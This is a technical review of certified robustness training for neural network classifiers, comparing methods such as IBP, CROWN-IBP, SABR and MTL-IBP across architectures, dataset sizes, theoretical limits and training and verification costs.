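Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations have limits too. Even a relaxation that bounds a whole layer jointly replaces the layer's possible outputs with the smallest convex set containing them, which can include values the layer cannot produce. In the paper's example, two hidden units can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The following layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the units can produce but 0 at (1, 1), so the lower bound is at most 0. A larger network helps here, because adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU units can make the analysis exact without changing the function. This is impossible with relaxations that treat each ReLU separately.

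These limits matter more for training than for the certified accuracies in benchmark tables, because a complete verifier is not subject to any of them, given enough time, but the leading training methods still rely on IBP bounds. None of the theorems gives the number of units a network would need to reach a given certified accuracy on images.

### The law of robustness

Dataset size enters through a theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke published in 2021 as *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a network, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If a network with p weights fits n noisy examples of dimension d, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

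√(nd/p).

A network "fits" the data when its training error is below the lowest error that any predictor could achieve on new data, given the noise in the labels. A network with as many weights as examples can fit them, but its Lipschitz constant is then of order √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Reducing the constant to order 1 requires about nd weights.

The theorem assumes that the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which smooth functions are nearly constant on most of the data. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) state that under this condition, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the data. With constants omitted from here on, one smooth function matches n random labels with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can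 represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L², so L must be at least √(nd/p).

CNN7 has nearly the same number of weights on every dataset, while n and d grow. The table leaves out all constants. Its last column gives the dimension d at which nd would equal p.

| Dataset | nd | Weights in CNN7 (p) | √(nd/p) | d at which nd = p |
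|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47 million | 13.3 million | 1.9 | 220 |
| CIFAR-10 | 154 million | 17.2 million | 3.0 | 340 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.2 billion | 17.3 million | 8.4 | 170 |
| 64×64 ImageNet | 15.7 billion | 17.7 million | 30 | 14 |

By this measure, the standard network becomes more constrained with each successive dataset. To keep the CIFAR-10 value of 3, a network would need about 140 million weights on Tiny ImageNet and 1.8 billion on 64×64 ImageNet.

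Von Berg and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because dividing all the scores by 100 makes the constant 100 times smaller without changing any prediction. They instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. They prove that, in high dimensions, a classifier that fits noisy data has a class stability of at most the order of √(p/(nd)), the reciprocal of the earlier expression, so high stability still requires about nd weights. This proof covers finite sets of classifiers. For networks with continuously varying weights, they prove a similar result for a related measure, the average gap between scores divided by the Lipschitz constant.

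Their experiments fit the predicted role of network size. They trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. For each image, they then increased the size of an attack until the prediction changed. The average distance to a changed prediction rose with width and then levelled off. Because these distances come from attacks, the true ones may be shorter. The main experiments varied network size and did not test how stability changes as n or d grows.

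### Whether the law applies to certified networks

The value of 3 for CIFAR-10 can't be read as an actual Lipschitz constant because the law's constants are unknown. Comparing datasets is safer, but the constants include the amount of label noise and the spread of the data, and both can differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The law also uses Euclidean distance, while the benchmarks let every pixel value change by up to ε. A certificate for those changes guarantees robustness only within a Euclidean distance of ε, which may be far below the law's limit.

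The dimension d may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are similar. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that many image datasets vary in comparatively few directions. Von Berg and colleagues note that d can stand for this intrinsic dimension if the data lie on a suitable curved surface, but they leave open whether the law breaks down when the intrinsic dimension is small. CNN7 would already have more than nd weights for CIFAR-10 if the intrinsic dimension were below about 340, and for 64×64 ImageNet only if it were below 14. If all three colour datasets had the same intrinsic dimension, the value would rise about fivefold instead of tenfold from CIFAR-10 to 64×64 ImageNet, entirely because of the extra images.

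The most serious objection is that the law covers only networks that fit their training data below the noise level, and certified networks probably do not. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives CNN7 a test error of about 9%, while the MTL-IBP networks in CTBench have test errors of 21% and 46% at the two radii. Their training errors could be lower, but when Mao and colleagues trained wider versions of CNN7 with IBP, certified accuracy rose even on the training images, so the standard width had left some of them uncertified. The law explains why a small, smooth network cannot memorise noise, but not why a certified network fails on images that the same architecture classifies correctly after ordinary training.

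If the law constrains certified networks in practice, widening CNN7 relaxes the constraint far more than deepening the network does. Doubling the width on CIFAR-10 halves the value from 3 to 1.5, but in the seven-layer linear model it also lowers the limit on tightness before training by a factor of 2.8. Adding two convolutions hardly changes the number of weights and leaves the value at 3, while adding two layers of 512 units to the linear model lowers the limit on tightness by a factor of 18.

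## Experiments that change the network and keep the method

Researchers have trained several networks with the same methods to learn what certified accuracy other architectures reach, and whether the best training method for CNN7 is also the best for them. The answers do not follow from the theorems. Experiments from 2020 and 2021 compared CNN7 with designs that have skip connections or parallel branches. Later experiments mostly used shallower, deeper or wider versions of CNN7.

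### Residual and densely connected networks

Xu and colleagues trained CNN-7, a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A WideResNet adds each block's input to its output, and a ResNeXt also splits the block into parallel branches. They trained each network with plain IBP and with their own version of CROWN-IBP, which uses loss fusion. Both methods finish with plain IBP training at the full radius, so they differ only earlier in training. The table shows certified accuracies (%), converted from the paper's verified errors.

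| Network | CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CROWN-IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 30.44 | 33.38 | 12.04 | 12.69 |
| DenseNet | 30.41 | 32.43 | 13.13 | 14.56 |
| WideResNet | 29.96 | 32.23 | 14.85 | 15.86 |
| ResNeXt | 29.59 | 31.75 | 12.30 | 13.05 |

CROWN-IBP beat IBP in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it led by 2.0 to 2.9 points, more than the gap between the best and worst networks, which was 0.9 points under IBP and 1.6 under CROWN-IBP. The choice of network mattered more on Tiny ImageNet, where CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 to 1.4 points and the best and worst networks were about 3 points apart. A WideResNet trained with IBP certified more images there than any of the other three networks trained with CROWN-IBP.

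CNN-7 came first on CIFAR-10 and last on Tiny ImageNet under both methods. The harder dataset may not be the only reason, because two of the other networks were larger on Tiny ImageNet. The WideResNet's widening factor rose from 4 to 10 and the ResNeXt had twice as many blocks, while CNN-7 kept the same filters.

Xu and colleagues certified every network with IBP alone, which may also have exaggerated the differences between networks. Among the Tiny ImageNet networks trained with CROWN-IBP, adversarial accuracy ranged from 19.04% for CNN-7 to 20.52% for the WideResNet, less than half the spread in certified accuracy. CNN-7 classified 6.4% of the test images correctly under attack but IBP could not certify them, compared with 4.7% for the WideResNet. A complete verifier might certify some of these images and reduce the WideResNet's lead.

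A year later, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 80 epochs on Tiny ImageNet and certified 17.64% of the test images, against 15.86% for the earlier WideResNet after 800 epochs. Their new initial weights and penalty terms account for little of this improvement, since plain IBP on the same network, also in 80 epochs, reached 17.16%, up from 12.04% in the 2020 experiment. Between the two experiments, the network had batch normalisation added after its wide linear layer, the test images were no longer cropped, and the training schedule changed. Shi and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes on Tiny ImageNet.

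Shi and colleagues also trained a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt, with batch normalisation after every convolutional and hidden linear layer. The next table gives their certified accuracies (%). The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are averages of five runs for CNN-7 and three for the other networks, while the Tiny ImageNet figures come from single runs. The warm-up is the period in which ε rises from zero to its final value.

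| Setting | Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Shi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CNN-7 | 87.97 | 87.96 | 88.97 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 87.07 | 86.90 | 88.24 |
| | ResNeXt | 84.64 | 84.76 | 86.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 160 epochs | CNN-7 | 32.99 | 30.33 | 34.42 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 32.55 | 29.93 | 34.09 |
| | ResNeXt | 31.72 | 28.74 | 33.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10-epoch warm-up | CNN-7 | 17.08 | 17.19 | 17.55 |
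| | Wide-ResNet | 17.00 | 16.35 | 17.51 |
| | ResNeXt | 12.85 | 10.89 | 14.23 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20-epoch warm-up | CNN-7 | 17.16 | 16.65 | 17.64 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 16.83 | 16.92 | 17.25 |
| | ResNeXt | 12.90 | 13.57 | 14.22 |

The new method came first in every row, but the order of IBP and CROWN-IBP was less stable. On MNIST, they differed by less than the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, lengthening the warm-up from 10 to 20 epochs reversed their order on all three networks.

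On CIFAR-10, IBP beat CROWN-IBP by 2.6 to 3.0 points on every network, whereas Xu and colleagues had found CROWN-IBP ahead by 2.0 to 2.9 points on every network. The ranking probably reversed mainly because training was shorter, at 160 epochs instead of the 2,000 in the earlier experiment. Shi and colleagues say that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion usually needs a longer schedule to do well.

The table only weakly supports Shi and colleagues' remark that CNN-7 performed best. Its lead over the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.3 to 0.4 points, about as large as the standard deviation between runs. In a shorter experiment with 70 epochs, the Wide-ResNet was 0.1 points ahead under both IBP and the new method. Shi and colleagues had removed the Wide-ResNet's average pooling layer because it lowered accuracy under all three methods. This made the network more like CNN-7, which has no such layer.

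The ResNeXt was three to six points behind CNN-7 on Tiny ImageNet, although it had been slightly ahead in the 2020 experiment. The two experiments used ResNeXts of different sizes. Shi and colleagues set the branch width to 8 on this dataset, while Xu and colleagues had set it to 32.

The new method's gain over IBP also varied with the network. On Tiny ImageNet, it was about 0.5 points on CNN-7 and the Wide-ResNet, but 1.3 to 1.4 points on the ResNeXt. A test on CNN-7 alone would have missed the larger gain.

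A possible reason is that IBP's bounds widen more in deeper networks at the start of training. Skip connections widen them further because IBP adds the widths of a block's input and output intervals, which doubles the width when the two are equally wide. Shi and colleagues show that halving the weights after each skip connection cancels this growth. On a ResNeXt for Tiny ImageNet, their initialization lowered verified error on the training images mainly in the early epochs.

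### Changing the parts inside the layers

A small change to a network can affect one training method more than another. In 160-epoch runs with CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues found that batch normalisation raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion from 23.9% to 31.2%. Without loss fusion, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 33.1%. Plain IBP gained 2.4 points.

Batch normalisation cut IBP's lead over the faster version of CROWN-IBP from nearly 7 points to about 2, and the slower version's lead over IBP from more than a point to 0.1. Results from two papers may therefore not be comparable if their "CNN7" networks have different normalisation layers.

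The effect of normalisation also depended on the training schedule. With plain IBP and 70 epochs, normalising just the convolutions lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 points, while normalising the hidden linear layer as well raised it to 0.3 points above the original network. With 160 epochs, normalising just the convolutions no longer lowered certified accuracy.

Researchers can also replace the activation function. Shi and colleagues list results by Lyu and colleagues, who used a parameterised ramp function instead of ReLU. Trained with CROWN-IBP for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this network reached a certified accuracy of 34.9%, against 33.1% for the earlier ReLU network. Lyu and colleagues also certified their network with tighter bounds than IBP's, so the activation function may not account for the whole improvement.

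A more radical design replaces the linear and convolutional layers with neurons that compute a distance between their inputs and their weights. In the same setting, a network of this kind had reached 35.1% after 800 epochs, slightly above the 35.0% that Shi and colleagues got from their best CNN-7 run. It reached only 31.6% when they cut its training to 160 epochs. The ranking of the two designs depended on how long they were trained, as did the ranking of IBP and CROWN-IBP.

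### A recurrent network and a transformer

Xu and colleagues also trained two networks to classify the sentiment of short texts when an attacker can replace up to six words with synonyms. One was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and the other was a transformer, which relates all the words to each other through attention. Both were tiny, with a single layer and a hidden size of 64, and the transformer used a simplified form of normalisation that is easier to verify.

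After ordinary training, the best of three verifiers certified 38.7% of the test sentences on the transformer and 0.6% on the LSTM. Certified training removed most of this difference. With IBP, the LSTM reached 76.2% and the transformer 76.6%, and with the counterpart of CROWN-IBP they reached 76.6% and 77.4%. The counterpart of CROWN-IBP scored higher on both networks, but on the LSTM its lead was smaller than the variation between the five runs. How easily a network could be verified after ordinary training was therefore a poor predictor of its certified accuracy after certified training.

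### Depth and width

Mao and colleagues tested their theory of propagation tightness by varying the depth and width of convolutional networks. They trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As depth increased to seven layers, certified accuracy rose and tightness fell quickly. Beyond seven layers, both trends reversed.

They interpret this as a sign of how strongly IBP constrains the network. In their view, the restrictions needed to tighten a deeper network's bounds outweigh the benefit of adding layers beyond the seventh.

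These accuracies come from the training images because Mao and colleagues wanted to know how well each network could fit its data under IBP training. They therefore don't establish that seven layers, the depth of CNN7, is best for a benchmark, which measures performance on new images. The paper gives no test results for the different depths. Accuracy might also peak at a different depth for SABR or MTL-IBP, which restrict the network less than IBP does.

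The training recipe could also have suited seven-layer networks better. Mao and colleagues used the initial weights, penalty terms and schedule of Shi and colleagues, who had checked the contribution of each component on CNN-7. A 13-layer network might need a longer warm-up or a different learning rate. Additional layers did not help under this recipe, but they might help under a different one.

Mao and colleagues varied the width of CNN7, training versions with 0.5 to 16 times the usual number of units per layer. Certified accuracy on the training images rose with each increase in width, but by less each time, while tightness gradually fell. For some widths, they also measured accuracy on test images using the complete verifier MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The methods tested this way included IBP-R, which combines adversarial training with a penalty based on IBP bounds.

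| Setting | Method | Widths compared | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1×, 4× | 98.83, 98.86 | 98.10, 98.23 |
| | SABR | 1×, 4× | 98.99, 98.99 | 98.20, 98.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1×, 4× | 97.44, 97.66 | 93.26, 93.35 |
| | SABR | 1×, 4× | 98.82, 98.48 | 93.38, 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1×, 2× | 67.93, 68.06 | 55.85, 56.18 |
| | IBP-R | 1×, 2× | 78.43, 80.46 | 60.87, 62.03 |
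| | SABR | 1×, 2× | 79.24, 79.89 | 62.84, 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1×, 2× | 47.35, 47.83 | 34.17, 33.98 |
| | SABR | 1×, 2× | 50.78, 51.56 | 34.12, 34.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 0.5×, 1×, 2× | 24.47, 25.33, 25.40 | 18.76, 19.46, 19.92 |
| | SABR | 0.5×, 1×, 2× | 27.56, 28.63, 28.97 | 20.54, 21.21, 21.36 |

The paper says that extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but in its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the wider IBP network's certified accuracy was 0.19 points lower than the standard one's. In every other setting, certified accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points. These gains are small for a network with about four times as many weights at double width, or sixteen times as many at quadruple width, but Mao and colleagues say that several years of work on training methods brought gains of a similar size.

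The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet test results include no network wider than 2×, so the gains at 8× and 16× are known only for training images. The table gives one figure per network and no measure of variation between runs. Shi and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points when they retrained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10. Many of the individual gains are in that range, but nearly every change is a gain, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

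Width matters much more when the network is too small for its task. Mao and colleagues also used IBP to train fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at 0.1. Certified accuracy was 67.71% with 100 units per layer, 73.77% with 200 and 79.89% with 400. Quadrupling the width added about 12 points, compared with 0.13 points for CNN7, which already seems to have most of the width that helps on MNIST.

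The benefit may also be specific to IBP-based training. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial training in which wider networks had higher standard accuracy but less stable predictions under perturbation, so a rule for choosing the width of certified networks may not apply to networks trained only against attacks.

### Smaller networks

CTBench repeated part of its comparison on the five-layer CNN5. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, certified accuracy was 92.88% for IBP, 92.62% for SABR and 92.49% for MTL-IBP. The standard CNN7 reached 93.90% with MTL-IBP, about 1.4 points higher than CNN5.

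IBP, the oldest of the three methods, came first on CNN5, but the comparison was not quite even because the experimenters reused settings they had tuned for CNN7. The best values of λ in SABR and α in MTL-IBP may change with the network. IBP has no such parameter, so reusing the settings could hurt it less. The three results are also within 0.4 percentage points of each other, a difference of 39 of the 10,000 test images.

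Kaulen and colleagues dealt with the problem of settings by comparing many models for each network. They compared the Pareto fronts of five networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model beats it on both standard and certified accuracy. If a network has a better front, someone who cares more about one accuracy than the other has better models to choose from.

In two of the results for wider networks, one accuracy measure rose while the other fell. When Mao and colleagues quadrupled the width of CNN7 and trained it with SABR on MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose by 0.47 points and standard accuracy fell by 0.34. Doubling the width with IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 raised standard accuracy by 0.48 points and lowered certified accuracy by 0.19. Neither wider network was clearly better or worse, and other settings might have improved both measures.

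In the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, a wide CNN7 was the strongest network overall, which agrees with the earlier tests of width. Some models based on the standard CNN7 and on CNN5 remained on the Pareto fronts, so the wide network was not the best choice for every trade-off. The verifier's limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured small networks, because a wide network usually has more unstable neurons to split.

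### Which rankings changed with the network

Researchers have compared IBP and SABR on a wider range of network sizes than any other pair of methods. The table shows SABR's certified accuracy minus IBP's, in percentage points. The result for CNN5 comes from CTBench and the others from Mao and colleagues.

| Setting | Smaller network | CNN7 | Wider CNN7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | not tested | 0.10 | 0.09 (4×) |
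| MNIST, 0.3 | −0.26 (CNN5) | 0.12 | 0.50 (4×) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.4 (four layers) | 6.99 | 7.10 (2×) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.2 (four layers) | −0.05 | 0.97 (2×) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.78 (CNN7 at half width) | 1.75 | 1.44 (2×) |

Where SABR led by more than a point on CNN7, it also led by a similar margin on the smaller and wider networks. The order changed only where the two methods were almost tied on CNN7. At 8/255, IBP led by 0.05 points, or five test images, on CNN7, but SABR led by almost a point on the wider network. Someone who tested only the standard CNN7 would have concluded that SABR brings no benefit at this radius.

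The ranking of SABR and IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shows a much larger reversal. On CNN7, SABR certified 2.0 points more images than IBP-R, but on a four-layer network IBP-R led by 4.3 points (62.0% against 57.7%). COLT, an older method that trains a network one layer at a time, also beat SABR on the smaller network, with 60.7%. At 8/255 on that network, SABR led with 31.2%, against 27.9% for IBP-R and 26.7% for COLT.

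Network size may not have caused this reversal. Mao and colleagues trained the SABR networks themselves but took the four-layer results for IBP-R and COLT from earlier papers by the developers, who had designed both methods around that network. Mao and colleagues also cut the verifier's time limit to 200 seconds for their own four-layer networks. IBP-R scored higher on the four-layer network in the earlier paper than on the standard CNN7 in Mao and colleagues' test, which suggests that tuning or verification differed between the papers.

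Xu et al. and Shi et al. ran their comparisons on other kinds of architecture, with residual networks, before SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP existed, so their results cannot show whether these newer methods would keep their lead on a WideResNet or a DenseNet.

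## What training and verification cost as networks grow

Certified training takes a few times as long as ordinary training, and for most methods that multiple stays roughly the same on larger networks. The running time of complete verification, however, depends on how many cases the verifier has to split, which can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. The best certified accuracies on CNN7 come from complete verification, so a larger network may be trainable with the same methods but take too long to certify in the same way.

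### The cost of a training step

Mao and colleagues express the training time of each method in CTBench as a multiple of T, the time ordinary training needs for one batch of images. M is the number of attack steps, counting restarts, and K is the number of classes. TAPS and STAPS use IBP on the first part of the network, and t is that part's share of T.

| Method | Time per batch | Work involved |
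|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T | one forward and one backward pass |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | (M + 1)T | attack, then ordinary step |
| IBP | 2T | lower and upper bounds |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | IBP, then linear bounds from the output back |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | attack, then IBP |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | IBP on the first part, one attack per class on the second |
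| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T | the same as TAPS, plus an attack on the whole network |

Network size affects training time only through T. IBP training of CNN7 took 5.6 times as long on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the same type of GPU and the same number of epochs. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images, so the time per image was 2.8 times as long. CNN7 performs about 2.9 times as many multiplications on the larger images, so ordinary training would slow down by about the same factor.

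TAPS is the exception because it runs a separate attack for every class. The table below shows the results of its formula for M = 3, which corresponds to CTBench's Tiny ImageNet setting of one attack step from each of three starting points.

| Share of T in the second part | K = 10 | K = 200 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8T | 81.8T | 401.8T |
| 1% | 2.4T | 10.0T | 42.0T |

SABR would take 5T in all six cases. TAPS is practical with many classes only if the second part of the network is very small. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBench left a single ReLU layer in that part, and training took 4.2 times as long as with IBP, or about 8T if IBP takes 2T.

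The formulas predict training time less reliably. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench lists eight attack steps and three restarts, which makes M = 24 and the predicted training time 13 times that of IBP. The measured time was only twice that of IBP. An attack step takes less computation than a full training step because it needs no gradients for the weights, but that explains only part of the difference.

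### How loss fusion removed the class factor

Like TAPS, CROWN-IBP originally needed more computation as the number of classes grew. Its linear bounds need one row of coefficients per output at every layer, so bounding K classes takes K times as much computation as an ordinary pass. The loss fusion of Xu and colleagues makes the loss the only output, so the bounds need just one row per layer.

If gᵢ is the score of the right class minus the score of wrong class i, the usual classification loss is

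L = log(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ)).

Without loss fusion, the method finds the lowest possible value of each margin gᵢ and inserts these values into the loss formula. Suppose there are two wrong classes, with g₁ = 1 + x and g₂ = 1 − x, where x ranges over [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so the bound on the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. But the two margins cannot both be 0, since they always add to 2.

Loss fusion bounds the sum inside the logarithm directly. Each margin lies between 0 and 2, where the straight line 1 − 0.432g is never below exp(−g). Adding the lines for the two margins gives 2 − 0.432(g₁ + g₂), where x cancels out, leaving 1.135. The bound on the loss is therefore log 2.135, or about 0.76, which is the true maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the separate one when both start from the same bounds on the margins.

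On four graphics cards, without loss fusion, an epoch of CROWN-IBP training of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 took 4.7 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. Loss fusion reduced this to 2.8 times. With loss fusion, the ratio was almost the same on Tiny ImageNet, at 2.9, even though that dataset has 20 times as many classes.

The DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt had higher multiples, from 3.7 to 4.8 across the two datasets. Memory was a tighter constraint than time. The WideResNet for Tiny ImageNet needed 10.9 GB in ordinary training and 39.1 GB with fused bounds.

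### Measured hours

In CTBench's CNN7 runs, training took most of the time on one dataset and certification took most of it on the other. The times are converted to hours, and each run used one NVIDIA L4 GPU.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certification | Tiny ImageNet: training | Tiny ImageNet: certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 19 | 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 53 | 56 | 3.6 |
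| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 31 | 5.0 |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 | 78 | 4.2 |
| STAPS | 13 | 83 | 92 | 7.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 42 | 1.4 |

Certification can take less time on Tiny ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10 because many images never reach the slow complete verifier. Misclassified images need no proof, and a network trained with MTL-IBP misclassifies 64% of test images on Tiny ImageNet but only 21% on CIFAR-10. An attack rules out some of the remaining images by finding a perturbation that changes the prediction. CTBench then tries IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds, and runs the complete verifier, MN-BaB, only on images that neither can certify.

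However, the 1.4 hours reported for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet are hard to reconcile with its accuracies. Adversarial accuracy exceeded certified accuracy by 0.76 points, which leaves 76 images unresolved. Those images alone would have taken 21 hours at the full time limit of 1,000 seconds each. Either MN-BaB stopped early on most of them or the published time is too low.

Kaulen and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the datasets. They used α,β-CROWN, another complete verifier based on branch-and-bound, with the same limit of 1,000 seconds. Averaged over all test images, verifying their MTL-IBP networks took 37 seconds per image on Tiny ImageNet and 47 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, or about 104 and 132 hours per network. IBP networks took longer on Tiny ImageNet, at 16 seconds per image compared with 7. They attribute the long verification time for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to the many images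 that only a complete verifier can certify. In the other settings, methods that need less computation often certify most of the images that can be certified.

### Unstable neurons and branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound slows down on larger networks because the verifier may have to split more neurons, and each split can double the number of sub-problems. Each sub-problem also needs new bounds, which take longer to compute on a larger network.

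Memory limits how many sub-problems a GPU can process at once. Kaulen and colleagues chose the largest number that fitted on their hardware, which was 1,024 for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on Tiny ImageNet.

Mao and colleagues estimated a lower and an upper bound on the share of unstable neurons. For the lower bound, they fed 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image through the network and counted the neurons that switched on or off between copies, which can miss some unstable neurons. For the upper bound, they used IBP and counted every neuron it could not prove stable. The table shows both bounds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, next to the certified accuracy three verifiers reached on the same networks.

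| Training method | Unstable neurons, sampled (%) | Unstable neurons, IBP (%) | Certified with IBP (%) | Certified with CROWN-IBP (%) | Certified with MN-BaB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
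| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLU units on CIFAR-10, so these shares correspond to 2,200 to 2,900 unstable neurons for IBP and 3,500 to 7,900 for MTL-IBP. A network with 1.8 million units, like the WideResNet that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2018, would have at least 27,000 at the shares sampled for MTL-IBP. A verifier rarely has to split all the unstable neurons, but the larger network has far more candidates for splitting.

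Whether a verifier runs out of memory can depend on how a network was trained as well as on its size. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks with only about 4,800 ReLU units. It finished on networks trained and checked at a radius of 0.1, but ran out of memory when they checked two of these networks at 0.15. They link the failures to additional unstable neurons at the larger radius. Networks of the same design trained at 0.3 did not cause this failure when checked at 0.3, so the outcome depended on whether training had prepared the network for the radius. Their GPU had only 12 GB of memory, and the failed checks might have finished on a newer one.

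Time limits can hide the effect of size. Kaulen and colleagues tuned and verified other versions of the network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Tuning MTL-IBP (hours) | Verifying MTL-IBP (seconds per image) | Verifying SABR (seconds per image) | Verifying IBP (seconds per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 114 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 182 | 16.6 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
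| CNN9 | 340 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| Wide CNN7 | 409 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 4.7 |

The wide CNN7 has about four times as many ReLU units as the narrow one, but verification took at most twice as long, and for MTL-IBP it was faster. These times don't show that complete verification scales well, because verification stops after 300 seconds per image and any unresolved image counts as uncertified. Some of the difficulty of verifying a larger network therefore appears as lower certified accuracy instead of longer runtime. The networks were also tuned separately, which may have made them easier or harder to verify.

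### The ranking depends on the verifier

The six training methods rank in exactly opposite orders under IBP bounds and MN-BaB. MTL-IBP ranks first with MN-BaB but last with IBP bounds, where its certified accuracy is almost zero. CROWN-IBP bounds give the same order as IBP bounds, except that the top two networks, trained with IBP and CROWN-IBP, swap places. For the network trained with IBP, replacing IBP bounds with MN-BaB raises certified accuracy by only 1.8 points.

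The choice between complete verifiers matters far less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Only 15 of the 10,000 test images were certified by just one of the two.

If a network is too large for complete verification, whoever trains it has to certify it with bounds like those from IBP or CROWN-IBP. The CNN7 results would then be a poor guide to choosing a training method. Copying the settings of the best network in CTBench could produce the worst certified accuracy of the six, even if the network were just as robust. Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz avoid this problem because their certificates need only one forward pass.

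Tighter incomplete verifiers are not an easy substitute. Maleki and colleagues tested several on an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units. At a radius of 0.1, linear programming certified 12.31% of the images. Semidefinite programming, which also tracks products of pairs of neurons, certified 86.15% but took 329 minutes per image. Their own method tracks only selected pairs and certified 52.31% in 0.31 minutes per image. Running the three from fastest to slowest, and using each slower method only for the wrong classes that the faster ones could not rule out, also certified 86.15% but still took 71 minutes per image. Speeding up the semidefinite stage reduced this to 45 minutes.

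### Retuning for cheap verification

The reversal is less damaging if the methods can be retuned. CTBench chose its settings for certified accuracy under MN-BaB, and for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it gave the IBP loss a weight of only 0.01. Raising that weight makes the bounds tighter, and at a weight of 1 the loss equals that of IBP training. With enough tuning, MTL-IBP should therefore do at least as well as IBP under any verifier, though it is unclear whether it would still do better.

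Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with settings from earlier papers and certified them with CROWN, which is tighter than CROWN-IBP but does no branching. With De Palma and colleagues' settings, MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 50.09% and a standard accuracy of 80.04%, compared with 53.21% and 67.35% for IBP. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was therefore about 3 points lower and its standard accuracy almost 13 points higher, a trade many users would accept. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of all four methods they tested were within 2.2 points of each other under CROWN, and SABR's was the highest.

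Completely verifying all 300 tuning trials for each method would have taken too much compute, so they scored the trials with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds and ran α,β-CROWN only on a selection of the best models. The models they found this way often beat earlier published results even under complete verification.

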